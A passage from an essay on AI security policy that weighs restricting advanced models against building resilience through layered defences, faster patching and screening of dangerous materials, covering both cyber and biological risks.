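A head start therefore helps defenders much less if they use it only to search for flaws. Users also have to install fixes quickly. Axios reports that Mythos took just 31 minutes to write an attack for a Windows flaw that was already public. Paying more people to maintain open-source software might improve security as much as giving another hundred companies access to Mythos.

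Nobody has measured how many attacks Glasswing prevented. The defenders' lead was short, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on some tests within months. Still, each fix remains useful after the lead ends, if users install it.

### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They consider restrictions on AI models brittle because protection depends on a single barrier. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train a capable model, that barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it will have prepared few other defenses.

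Resilience relies on many defences, and small improvements to each one multiply. Suppose an attacker must get past six independent defences, each of which stops half of all attempts. One attack in 64 succeeds. If each defence instead stops two thirds, one in 729 succeeds, which would offset an elevenfold increase in attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds a similar effect for speed. If defenders become slightly faster at detecting attackers, relative to the time attackers need to get past each defence, they can withstand far more attacks. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking accounts after failed logins.

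The history of software supports this approach. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding some kinds of flaw, and that anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems and put more money into using the tools. When worms began spreading across the internet, society responded with better browsers, faster updates and rewards for people who reported flaws, and did not restrict access to computers.

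Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and small government agencies at real risk, and accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run. They admit that governments have been bad at building resilience, which needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

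The approach is much less convincing for harms that nobody can undo. A company can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can reverse the deaths from an epidemic. Internet security also improved because people learned from attacks that did limited damage, whereas the first successful attack with an engineered virus could kill millions before anyone learned from it. Barnett and Scher reject a strategy based mainly on defensive technology because they believe biological weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments may have to limit the spread of some capabilities and should prepare ways to do so before they know which ones.

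Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI restrictions would gain only months, and that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They would screen DNA orders more thoroughly, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. They call this resilience, but it also restricts access, because fewer people could then make a weapon. Much of the disagreement over biology is therefore about whether to restrict the AI model or the materials. Controls on materials affect far fewer innocent people, but they fail if an attacker can find an unscreened supplier or design something the screeners don't recognise. Restricting the model as well would give some protection in those cases, as long as no equally capable model was free to download.
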